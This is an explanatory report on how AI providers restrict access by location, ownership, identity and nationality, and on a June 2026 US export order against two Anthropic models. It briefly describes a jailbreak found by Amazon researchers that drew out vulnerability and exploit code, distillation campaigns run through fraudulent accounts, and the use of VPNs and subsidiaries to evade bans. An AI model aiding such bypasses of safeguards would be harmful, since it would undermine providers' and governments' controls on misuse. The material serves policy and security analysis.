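# Restricting AI Model Access by Nationality and the Problem of Proxy Users

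## How a hosted AI model is reached, and the tests that decide who may use it

Governments and AI companies both restrict who may use powerful AI models, governments mostly through export law and companies through their terms of service. Many of these rules aim to keep the strongest models away from hostile states and the companies those states control. For example, Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, sells no commercial access in China. In June 2026 the US government went much further and ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from two new models. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein recounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that Anthropic had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

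How far any such rule can work depends on what a company can observe about the people who use its models.

### Weights and hosted models

A trained model consists of its weights, billions of numbers that determine how it responds. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run a copy. Some developers publish their weights for download, after which they cannot control who uses the model or see what people do with it.

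A hosted model stays on a company's servers. The user sends it a request (a prompt) over the internet and receives only the answer. Rozenshtein points out that because the weights never reach the user, an export control on weights alone would not affect ordinary users and would mainly restrict the developer's own foreign employees. A rule meant to apply to users has to cover requests and answers. Hosting makes such a rule possible because the company can refuse a request or close an account at any time.

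### The path of one request

The simplest way for a programmer to have Claude look for flaws in a piece of software is through a personal account. According to Anthropic's *Privacy Policy*, the company collects her name, email address, phone number, prompts and Claude's answers, as well as payment details if she subscribes. Anthropic also uses her IP address, the number that identifies a device or network on the internet, with other signals to infer her country or region. She can stop Claude from using her location in features such as local search, but Anthropic's *Does Claude use my location* describes the location check for compliance as mandatory.

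Software reaches the model through an API, a channel for requests from one program to another. An API account usually belongs to a business. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* allow such a customer to build Claude into products for its own users. If our programmer works in a start-up's coding tool, the start-up sends her request to Anthropic under its own account. Anthropic sees the prompt and knows which customer sent it, but only the start-up has any information about her, and that may be just an email address.

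The customer can narrow this gap by attaching a user ID to each request. Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools* leaves that choice to the customer and advises hashing the ID, which turns a username into a fixed string that is hard to reverse. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* likewise recommends a hashed identifier without requiring one. The provider can then tell that one person sent forty requests, but not who that person is. OpenAI's customers have a reason to supply identifiers. According to its *Cybersecurity checks*, when suspicious traffic comes from an organisation that supplies none, OpenAI may suspend the whole organisation; with identifiers, it may suspend the one user. EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026) that from 20 November 2026 OpenAI would also screen outside services that give their users direct access to its models.

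A cloud company may also stand between the customer and the developer. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells many developers' models through a service named Bedrock. AWS runs its own copy of each model in accounts the developer cannot enter, so the developer sees no logs, prompts or answers, according to AWS's *Data protection* page. Only AWS can monitor use, and how much it monitors varies by model. For Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, Anthropic's recent flagship models, AWS keeps prompts and answers for up to 30 days and its reviewers may read them, according to its *Data retention* page. Anthropic set this condition, and some large customers can obtain an exemption. For the older Claude Opus 4.8, AWS keeps nothing. For OpenAI's hosted models, AWS stores only the traffic that its automated filters flag, according to *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. AWS does not send the content to the developer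 in any of these cases.

Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS* guide describes a second arrangement for selling Claude through AWS, in which Anthropic runs the model and processes the prompts while AWS handles login, billing and identity data. So Anthropic may see almost nothing or quite a lot about a customer who buys Claude through Amazon, depending on which product the customer picked. People who want to hide can exploit this difference. Anthropic has found networks of fraudulent accounts that spread their traffic over its own API and third-party cloud platforms. Some of these accounts supply relays, which are servers that forward requests from barred users under someone else's name.

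### Two feared harms

One fear is that a rival will copy a model through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. A rival can do it without permission by sending a model large numbers of prompts and using the answers as training examples. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, mostly aimed at coding and the use of software tools. It also reported that when Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within a day.

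The other fear is that a model will help an attacker, for example by finding an unknown flaw in a hospital's computer system and writing a program to exploit it. Developers try to prevent this by training the model to refuse, filtering requests and answers, and monitoring accounts. A jailbreak is a way of prompting the model that gets past these safeguards. People can disagree bitterly about how much a given jailbreak helps an attacker, and the June 2026 order grew out of one such dispute.

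Distillation takes a large volume of queries, so a provider can look for it in traffic. But getting useful attack code might take only one conversation, which may look much like the work of someone paid to defend the same system.

### What each test measures

Providers have six kinds of test at hand. No company relies on one alone.

| Test | What it measures | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
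| Location | The country a connection appears to come from | Where the user sits, if the traffic passes through a server elsewhere |
| Payment and phone details | The country behind a card or phone number | Whether the cardholder is the person using the account |
| Company ownership | Who controls the customer | Whom the customer works for or sells to |
| Verified identity | Whether a real person matches a government document | Whether that person writes the prompts, and on whose behalf |
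| Nationality | A person's citizenship | Where the person lives, and who receives the answers |
| Content of the request | What the user asks for, and in what pattern | Who is asking, and why |

Location is the easiest test to apply, but it misses users in barred countries who connect through a server abroad, and it blocks some travellers from permitted countries. OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories* warns customers from permitted countries that they may have trouble logging in while visiting an unsupported one, and that the error can persist after they return home. OpenAI also blocks users who pay by a method from outside its list of supported countries.

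Ownership matters because a company can change its address more easily than its owners. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) barred any business more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by firms headquartered in unsupported regions, wherever the business operates. Registration records can help to check what a company says about its ownership. Under OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* rules, a business may have to supply its legal name, address and tax or registration number, which OpenAI may compare with official records. This paperwork does not show who the company's clients are.

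For individuals, both companies ask for a physical government document and sometimes a live selfie to match against it. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says the purpose is to confirm who the user is. OpenAI also limits each person to verifying one account or organisation. A citizen can still verify an account for someone else to use, but can't verify many under the same name.

Verifying a user's identity does not necessarily establish their nationality. OpenAI accepts driver's licences, residence permits and employment authorisation cards, so its check does not sort people by citizenship. Even a passport may not show whether someone counts as foreign under US export rules. Those rules, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers, define a "foreign person" as someone who is not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident or one of certain protected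 people, such as refugees. The Bureau's definitions treat "foreign national" as a synonym, so a Chinese citizen with a US green card, whom most people would call a foreign national, is not one under these rules. A company would need immigration records as well as passports to apply the legal definition.

Public evidence does not show whether any provider now screens individuals by nationality. In October 2026, Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) collected complaints from people who had lost their accounts after submitting Russian documents. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) added the case of a paying subscriber in New Zealand and noted that Anthropic had not confirmed nationality as the cause. Anthropic's stated policy since 12 November bases eligibility on a user's location and a company's ownership. According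 to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026), some Chinese passport holders said they lost their accounts after verification, while others said they kept theirs. EconoTimes also reported that access from an unsupported place can prompt an identity check, so some of these users may have lost their accounts because of an earlier connection rather than their passport.

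Content checks look at what the user is trying to do. OpenAI automatically monitors the use of API models that it rates as high or critical cybersecurity risks, and temporarily limits access when suspicious activity passes a threshold. It acknowledges that the system will sometimes flag legitimate security work. Distillation poses the opposite problem, because each request can look innocent. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. Thousands of honest users might write such a prompt, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts are evidence of distillation. A provider can detect this pattern only by comparing activity across those accounts.

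### The account holder and the beneficiary

Every test except the content check describes the account holder or their connection and card, but the concern is the beneficiary, meaning whoever ends up using the answers. The two are usually the same person. However, an engineer in Ohio with an American passport, a local bank card and a home internet connection could ask Claude a series of questions and email the answers to a client in a barred country. She would pass the tests of location, payment, identity and nationality, and the ownership test too if she worked through her own company. The content check might stop her if the questions were alarming enough, but it could not reveal the client.

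Restrictions on AI access are concerned with the person whom export law for physical goods calls the end-user. The Bureau of Industry and Security defines the end-user as the person abroad who receives and ultimately uses an item, which excludes forwarding agents and intermediaries. An exporter of machine tools can at least ask for the name and address of the factory where the machine will be installed. A company that hosts an AI model delivers text to a screen, and whoever reads it can pass it on at no cost.

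Providers deal with this mostly by contract. Anthropic's commercial customers are responsible for all activity under their accounts. They may not resell the service without approval, use it to train competing models, or give access to people whom US law bars, and they must cooperate with reasonable requests to verify their identity and how they use the service. These clauses give Anthropic grounds to suspend an account once it learns of a breach, but it still relies on customers' honesty or unusual traffic to find out.

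People who accept this description of the problem still disagree about what to do. Some would exclude users by country, ownership or nationality. They argue, as Anthropic did when it tightened its ownership rule, that authoritarian governments can compel companies under their control to share data or assist intelligence services wherever those companies operate. Others would restrict dangerous capabilities instead, releasing them only to users who pass a review for a stated purpose, as *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) proposes for cyber defenders and as OpenAI does in its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. Defenders of open access would let people use these models across borders, because they expect the barriers to hinder honest foreign users more than a determined adversary.

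## The June 2026 order barring foreign nationals from two Anthropic models

The United States has once applied a nationality rule to an AI model that the public was already using. The rule lasted eighteen days, from 12 to 30 June 2026, and Americans could not use the model throughout that time either.

### Two models and one letter

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model but differ in their safeguards. Fable 5 went to the general public with automated filters that block requests resembling cyberattack work. Mythos 5 has fewer such limits and, according to Nolan's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (2026), went only to vetted partners who already had Claude Mythos Preview.

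The June order covered only Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Accounts of it often confuse Mythos 5 with Mythos Preview, an earlier model that Anthropic had offered since April to selected organisations so that they could find and fix flaws in their software. The law firm HSF Kramer, for instance, dates the release of Mythos 5 to April.

The order was a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, which reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. Lutnick told the company to obtain a licence before exporting, re-exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". He threatened criminal and civil penalties and gave no reason for the restriction, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carried Bloomberg's report.

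Anthropic could not verify nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers. The programmer Willison (2026) had a script sending Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute, and *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* records the last reply just before 9:58 p.m. Eastern time. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a source familiar with Anthropic who said the company had 90 minutes to pull the model. If the 90 minutes began with the letter, the company missed the deadline by about three hours.

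Even a perfect check at Anthropic's own login would have covered only part of the traffic, because many people reach Claude through another company's product. Greenberg Traurig warned in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that the duty might pass to those companies. An American business that had built Fable 5 into its coding tools might have to identify which of its employees and contractors were foreign nationals, block their requests to the model, and find every automated system that sent prompts on their behalf. HSF Kramer noted that Anthropic amended its privacy policy during the episode to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality, presumably so that it could comply.

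### Who counted as foreign

Sources differ on whom the order barred. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), it barred all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including those on the company's own staff. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported that only US citizens were to have access to the models.

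Lutnick put "foreign person" in quotation marks, which points to the term defined in the export regulations. That definition excludes lawful permanent residents and protected refugees, so his wording rules out the citizens-only version. The definition also covers organisations incorporated outside the United States, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes.

The licence requirement applied to any destination worldwide as well as to foreign persons. Read literally, it meant Anthropic needed a licence to serve an American who opened Fable 5 in Paris, so the company would have had to know each user's location as well as their legal status.

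### The disputed cause

The dispute started with Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. On Thursday 11 June, according to press reports that Nolan collected, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, warned senior officials about Fable 5. Amazon researchers had used a series of prompts to get the model to give information about cyberattacks when it should have refused. An unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, but Nolan could not establish whether Amazon ran the tests at the government's request.

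David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump and former White House AI czar, gave the government's side in a post on X the day after the order. He wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak, that the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Rozenshtein quotes Sacks as saying that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Senior officials told Politico that they had spent hours asking for cooperation before turning to export controls.

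Anthropic described the finding as minor. On 12 June it said that the technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws, and that this had turned up a few simple, known vulnerabilities. On 30 June, after reviewing the report with the government and Amazon, it added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic had by then run the same tasks on weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI, all found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. It tried at least eight.

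Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models, so others could repeat the comparison. If the result is right, the Amazon technique gave foreign users only what they could already get from a Chinese model.

The government's worry went beyond that one technique. According to Nolan, an administration official told Axios that rival models did not pose the same risk because none exceeded Mythos's level. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, and Fable 5 is the same model with filters. Anyone who fears that underlying ability will see a way past the filters as a warning, even if people have used it only for routine work so far. Anthropic replied that the technique unlocked probably harmless requests, which its filters deliberately block as a safety margin, and that nobody had found a jailbreak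 that unlocks a wide range of attacks.

Officials have offered little to rebut Anthropic's tests. At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), said that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to another Commerce office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. By Anthropic's account, that centre's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the office Kessler pointed to rated the safeguards more highly than the order implied.

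It is harder to tell whether Amodei refused to act. Nolan's source said that Anthropic had heard nothing about a national security threat before it got its 90 minutes, but Politico described several calls in which Amodei told officials that the bypass was narrow. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless the source was referring only to formal notice.

Some observers suspected that a grudge against Anthropic was behind the order. The Pentagon had already labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for "all lawful purposes", and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order as proof that the Pentagon had been right. Sacks denied that the dispute and the order were linked. Dean Ball, an AI policy expert who had briefly served in the Trump administration, said he could not tell whether the order was legal harassment of one company or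 extreme hawkishness.

Albergotti reported another possible cause in Semafor. One person familiar with the matter told him that the White House acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had accessed Mythos, but this claim remains unconfirmed. Albergotti could not say which group it was, how it got in or how the White House found out. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that officials had not raised Chinese access in their talks about the jailbreak and the controls. Albergotti identified Mythos as the model launched in April, which was Mythos Preview, so the alleged access may not have involved either of the models that Lutnick restricted. Nolan, summarizing the report, cites "unnamed sources", although Albergotti cited only one, and says the group used the jailbreak that Amazon found, which Albergotti had not reported.

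Barring foreign nationals could not have fixed the jailbreak, which would work just as well for Americans. According to Sacks, the administration had wanted Anthropic to fix the model or withdraw it from everyone. Export law let Commerce force Anthropic to act within hours, but only by restricting exports. That limit probably explains the order's focus on foreigners better than any evidence about who was misusing Fable 5.

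### The terms on which access returned

Negotiations ran daily for two weeks. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick and other senior officials, while Amodei kept a lower profile, which helped reduce friction.

Lutnick partly relented on 26 June, though Fable 5 remained unavailable. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his second letter, which removed the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for organisations listed in an annex, their foreign national employees and Anthropic's foreign national employees. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Lutnick reserved the right to change it at any time.

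This second letter replaced the nationality test with approval of the employer. An Indian engineer at an approved electricity company, for example, could now use Mythos 5. Commerce had concluded that the safeguards around these organisations were adequate, and it did not ask them to remove their foreign staff. The same day, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model to a short list of government-approved partners, without any export order.

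Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, citing Anthropic's promises to look for and report security risks, work with the government on how it releases current and future models, and disclose malicious activity involving Fable or Mythos (Baran, 2026, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). Commerce may bring the licence requirement back if Anthropic breaks these promises or if circumstances change.

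Anthropic published its own, longer list of commitments. It promised officials early access to any model that materially advances capabilities relevant to national security, and to the model's safeguards, so that they could test both before a broad release. It would also tell the government about significant jailbreaks, share its reports on malicious users before publication, and set aside staff and computing power for joint research. Anthropic and the government had trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also stops more harmless coding requests. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Some of the partners due to receive Mythos 5, including foreign ones, were still waiting for approval then.

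Neither list includes a check on users' nationality. The government settled for better filters and earlier warning, and kept the threat of another order. An executive order of 2 June had invited developers to show the government their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The scheme is voluntary, but in July Kessler told the House hearing that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not take part.

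### Whether using a model counts as an export

US controls on civilian exports rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which BIS applies through the Export Administration Regulations. The regulations govern goods, software and "technology", which means information, such as the process for making an advanced chip, needed to develop, produce or use another item.

Under the deemed export rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. The rule exists because people can take what they learn abroad. If a laboratory in Boston shows a controlled design to a researcher who was born in Iran and has since become a Canadian citizen, it has exported the design to Canada. Employers of foreign scientists have long had to follow this rule, and it is why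 Lutnick's order could apply to Anthropic's own staff.

Lutnick acted through an "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell one company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular transaction. BIS does not have to publish a draft or invite comments, and it has used such letters before to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Kessler said that other departments do not necessarily review these letters as they do licence applications, and that they had not reviewed this one. BIS could therefore act quickly, without another department having to check its reasoning.

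According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Lutnick cited two legal grounds: a section of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when an item might go to military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the two models' reported hacking abilities give some factual basis for fearing foreign military intelligence, but finds no precedent for using that fear to require a licence for every foreign person in the world.

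Four members of Congress from both parties pressed Lutnick on the same points in an 18 June letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), published by Rep. Liccardo's office. They asked what evidence showed a military intelligence use, whether Commerce had followed the Act's interagency and public notice process for emerging technologies, and whether models already in unrestricted use had the same capability.

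It is also unclear whether Anthropic exports anything when it answers a prompt. Rozenshtein listed three things that could be controlled: the model's weights, certain outputs, or any access to the running model.

Weights fit the law best because they are the technology itself, and giving a foreign person a copy is plainly a release. A control on weights would apply mainly to foreign employees at Anthropic, and presumably to those at cloud companies that hold copies. Rozenshtein warns that such a control could shut out some of the researchers best placed to repair the safeguards.

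The government could control a model's outputs on the theory that an answer is itself technology. Suppose a user abroad asks for a program that breaks into a hospital network and Fable 5 writes it. If the answer contains information needed to develop or use an item on the control list, such as equipment for conducting cyberattacks, then Anthropic has released that information to a foreigner, whether or not the user learned anything about the model. Most answers contain no such information, so this theory supports a ban on all use only if the filters are too weak to stop the dangerous ones. The dispute over the Amazon jailbreak therefore also mattered legally. But Lutnick did not base his letter on this theory. He named the two models but mentioned no particular outputs and identified no controlled item that they would help to make.

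His letter depended on the broadest theory, that any use of the model by a foreign person is an export. BIS had long taken the opposite view of remote computing. Mayer Brown points to three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which BIS treated remote access to cloud software as outside its rules so long as the customer received no technology or source code. Under this reasoning, a customer who rents time on a remote computer or uses accounting software through a browser receives results, not the machine or the program. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes the old guidance, which put computing services outside the regulations because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user".

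Harvard Law Review applies the point to AI. A user of Fable 5 sees a reply on a screen but never the weights, the architecture or the source code. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that merely having potential access to technology does not count as a release, because a release has to reveal the technology.

Commerce's best reply is that if a rival can copy much of a model's ability by questioning it, a practice called distillation, then answering the questions slowly hands over the technology. Harvard Law Review counters that engineers can sometimes, with great effort, reconstruct source code from the version of a program that a computer runs, yet the regulations expressly exclude that version from the deemed export rule. The comparison is fair but not decisive, since Anthropic has reported distillation on a scale of millions of exchanges. But that evidence supports restricting bulk querying by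 competitors much more than restricting one person asking one question.

Anthropic might also have argued that Fable 5 was exempt because the regulations don't cover software that has already spread widely, and the model was available to hundreds of millions of people. It is unclear whether sanctions law would have served Commerce better. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, but the statute behind them bars restrictions on "informational materials", which may well include an AI model's answers.

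Rozenshtein called the legal framework plausible on its face, but he was writing on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter. Harvard Law Review, which had the text, found it a considerable stretch to treat a chat with the model as a release of its technology. That judgement looks better supported for ordinary users, but the order had a much stronger legal basis for foreign employees with access to the weights. A court might have distinguished between the two groups. Legion LegalTech, a company with staff in Canada that had used Fable 5, sued on 23 June to have the order set aside, but Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, while the case was still pending.

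### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress was already considering a law on remote use when Lutnick wrote his letter. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS license remote access, as it can exports, re-exports and transfers. The text that the House passed, Congress' *Remote Access Security Act*, defines remote access as access by a foreign person to a controlled item, over a network, from somewhere other than where the item is. The Commerce Secretary would first have to determine that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

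If the bill became law, BIS would no longer have to argue that a prompt and a reply amount to a release. A foreign person using a model on a remote server would fall within the definition, even if that person lived in Chicago. BIS would still have to show that a hosted model is an item under the Act.

The bill would also penalise people who provide remote access without authority, including a citizen who lends an account to a client in Shanghai. Its effect is less clear if the citizen types the client's questions herself and emails him the answers. Because the client would never have accessed the model, BIS would again have to argue that the answers are controlled technology.

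The Senate version is much narrower. *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), from Sen. McCormick's office, describes it as limited to persons from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China, including Hong Kong and Macau, and to items on the Commerce Control List. It would not apply to a Canadian using Fable 5. It might not cover Fable 5 at all, because the Trump administration rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era regulation that would have added model weights to that list.

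Senator Dave McCormick argued for the bill by saying that BIS currently "has no authority to require a license" when foreign firms train AI on American chips remotely. In discussing the June order, Mayer Brown reasons that if Congress thinks BIS needs a new law to control remote access, BIS probably lacks the power now. A bill that has not passed is usually weak evidence of what existing law means, but this one carries more weight because, according to WilmerHale, BIS itself had pushed for it.

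The House approved its version of the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026 (Wise, 2026, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access*). The bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee, the last step recorded in The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act* tracker. It will lapse if the Senate does not act before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

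Controls on remote access to chips have moved faster. On 15 November 2026 BIS issued a rule against using data centres in third countries to get round its chip restrictions. WilmerHale's lawyers see it as a significant exception to the old guidance on cloud computing, made without the statute BIS had asked for. Eastland reported in early December, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, that congressional leaders had agreed to add similar limits, backed by McCormick, to the annual defence bill. Those limits are aimed at Chinese firms that rent advanced chips abroad and do not cover someone who sends prompts to a model that an American company runs.

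### China's draft rules

China's draft export rules of October 2026, by contrast, would control the transfer of a model but leave hosted use open to foreigners. This is close to the narrowest of Rozenshtein's three options, the control on weights. A company would have to know who receives a copy of its model, much as machinery exporters already have to know their buyers, but not the nationality of everyone who uses the hosted version. The rules would not stop a foreign competitor from training on the model's answers or a foreign attacker from asking it for exploit code.

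## The case for excluding users by country, ownership and nationality

Supporters of exclusion worry mainly about what a government can force its companies to do, so they do not have to believe that any particular foreign user means harm. Anthropic made this argument in September 2025, when it barred Chinese-owned businesses wherever they operate. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) noted that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already called publicly for technological sanctions on China.

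### Compulsion, copying and a lead of months

Anthropic wrote that companies controlled by authoritarian states "face legal requirements that can compel them to share data" or to cooperate with intelligence services. It said these requirements are hard to resist wherever the companies operate, and whatever "the personal preferences of the individuals at those companies". A reviewer might interview the managers of a Chinese firm's Singapore office and correctly conclude that they were honest and their project harmless, but an order to the parent company in Beijing could still override them. If Anthropic is right, a provider should check who controls the company instead of vetting people one by one.

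Anthropic named no statute. Writers on the subject usually cite China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, which obliges organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work. Because the duty applies to individuals too, someone could cite the law to argue for excluding Chinese citizens as well as Chinese companies, though Anthropic's published policy does not exclude people on the basis of citizenship.

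The best evidence that commercial AI reaches the Chinese military is the military's procurement contracts. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) cites the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, which documented dozens of army contracts for systems built on DeepSeek's models. Another research group, CSET, analysed nearly 3,000 AI-related army contracts and found that state policy creates systematic pathways from commercial laboratories to the armed forces. These contracts show the army buying Chinese models, but supporters of exclusion have to infer that Chinese companies also give it answers they obtained as customers of American companies.

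Access also helps rivals copy American models. The United States controls about 74% of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China about 14%, according to a Federal Reserve analysis cited by Just Security. American limits on chip sales aim to preserve that gap, but a laboratory that trains its model on Claude's answers gets some of the benefit of chips it could not buy. Just Security concedes that outsiders can hardly measure that benefit. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) went further in a joint report on Chinese models, attributing much of China's apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American models.

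According to Just Security, Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. That lead gives organisations using Claude Mythos Preview to repair their software more time to do so before attackers have a similar model. Developers also need the time to earn back what they spend on training, which they cannot do if a rival gives away a close copy. A barrier that only delays rivals can therefore serve both purposes, even if it eventually fails.

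The committee's chairmen also cited the history of Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese makers of telecoms equipment. A House committee warned about them in 2012, but American carriers kept buying because the equipment was cheap and worked, and taxpayers later spent billions on removing it. That history is about American use of Chinese technology, while the problem here is Chinese use of American technology. It supports acting early more than it supports any particular rule on access.

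### From country blocks to identity checks

Anthropic at first restricted use only by location. Its March 2024 terms for customers of Google's Vertex AI cloud limited them and their users to the countries Anthropic supported. OpenAI's products were also unavailable in China, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025). Someone in Shanghai can get round a country block with a virtual private network (VPN), which routes her traffic through a server abroad. Her employer may not need a VPN, because a subsidiary it registers in Singapore would be a customer in a permitted country.

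Anthropic said it introduced its ownership rule in September 2025 because of the use of foreign subsidiaries. The rule bars companies controlled from an unsupported region, which "includes" those more than 50% owned from one. The 50% figure therefore seems to be an example of control rather than a minimum, so Anthropic could presumably also refuse a company that a Chinese parent controls with a smaller stake.

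Anthropic counts indirect ownership. Suppose a firm in Hangzhou owns all of a Cayman Islands holding company, which owns 60% of a software business in Singapore. Anthropic would refuse the Singapore business. It would accept a Californian start-up whose founders hold Chinese passports, and an American consultancy with Chinese clients.

The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority-controlled by China, Russia, Iran, and North Korea* called the rule the first of its kind from a major American AI company. The rule also covers customers who buy Claude through a cloud provider. An Anthropic executive put the cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars and admitted that competitors would gain some of the business.

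The idea came from sanctions law. When the Treasury blocks a company's assets, its fifty-percent rule automatically extends the block to firms the company owns. The Commerce Department wrote a similar Affiliates Rule for its Entity List, a blacklist of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods and technology. It suspended the rule until November 2026 as part of a trade truce with China. According to Just Security, the risk intelligence firm Kharon found that blacklisted Chinese companies had set up new, unrestricted subsidiaries within weeks.

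Chinese companies also got round Anthropic's rule. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* summarises a Financial Times investigation from July 2026. Ant, a Chinese financial technology company, gave employees corporate Claude accounts linked to its Singapore entity. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, reimbursed engineers for personal subscriptions that they used through VPNs. Other companies used foreign subsidiaries and cloud services such as Microsoft's Azure. These practices breached Anthropic's terms but reportedly did not break American or Chinese law.

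Company records might expose Ant's accounts but not ByteDance's, because a ByteDance engineer who pays with her own card looks like any other subscriber. Anthropic now looks for other signs, such as the time zone set on a user's computer.

An identity check can cover personal accounts, and Anthropic began introducing one in April 2026. An outside company, Persona, collects and holds the identity documents and selfies. Help Net Security's *Anthropic tests user trust with ID and selfie checks for Claude* (2026) reported that no other major chatbot, including ChatGPT and Gemini, required such a check. Anthropic said the check was meant to prevent abuse, enforce its policies and meet legal obligations, and did not present it as a measure against China.

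Most users are never asked to verify their identity. Anthropic said at the start that the check applied to a "small number of cases", according to Biometric Update's *Anthropic adds limited biometric ID verification from Persona to Claude*. In June a spokesman told reporters that a new privacy policy would let users with flagged accounts appeal by proving their identity, when they might otherwise have lost the account (SC Media, *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users*, 2026). Anthropic later extended verification to businesses, which supply their legal name, address and registration number.

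Users who pass the check can still lose their accounts. One user told EconoTimes that they were approved on 31 October, but that their account was closed on 12 November after a second review. Anthropic had not published the total number of checks or closures by then, so outsiders cannot tell how many barred users it has caught.

Users removed by a check on flagged accounts can also easily return by registering again. Roman Dushkin, who runs a Russian technology company, told Kommersant (*Нейросеть ввела паспортный контроль*, 2026) that one of his employees lost an account and registered another. Dushkin kept his own account and suspected this was because he had never submitted any documents.

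### Why a nationality rule means checking everyone

A nationality rule, like the one the US government imposed in June 2026, is the strictest of these measures and would cover a case the others miss. Suppose a ByteDance engineer moves to Singapore and pays for Claude herself. She lives in a permitted country, no company owns her account, and she passes an identity check, so only her citizenship would exclude her.

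But citizenship is hard to observe. An IP address suggests a user's country, and public registers list companies, but nothing in a prompt shows its author's citizenship. The provider therefore has to ask every user, including Americans, because it doesn't know in advance who is foreign. It must then either accept everyone's word or require proof from everyone.

Citizenship can also be hard to prove with documents. An ordinary American driver's licence does not prove it, and the United States has no national identity card, so many Americans without a passport would have no proof of citizenship on Anthropic's list of accepted documents. A birth certificate would prove citizenship, but it has no photograph to match against a selfie.

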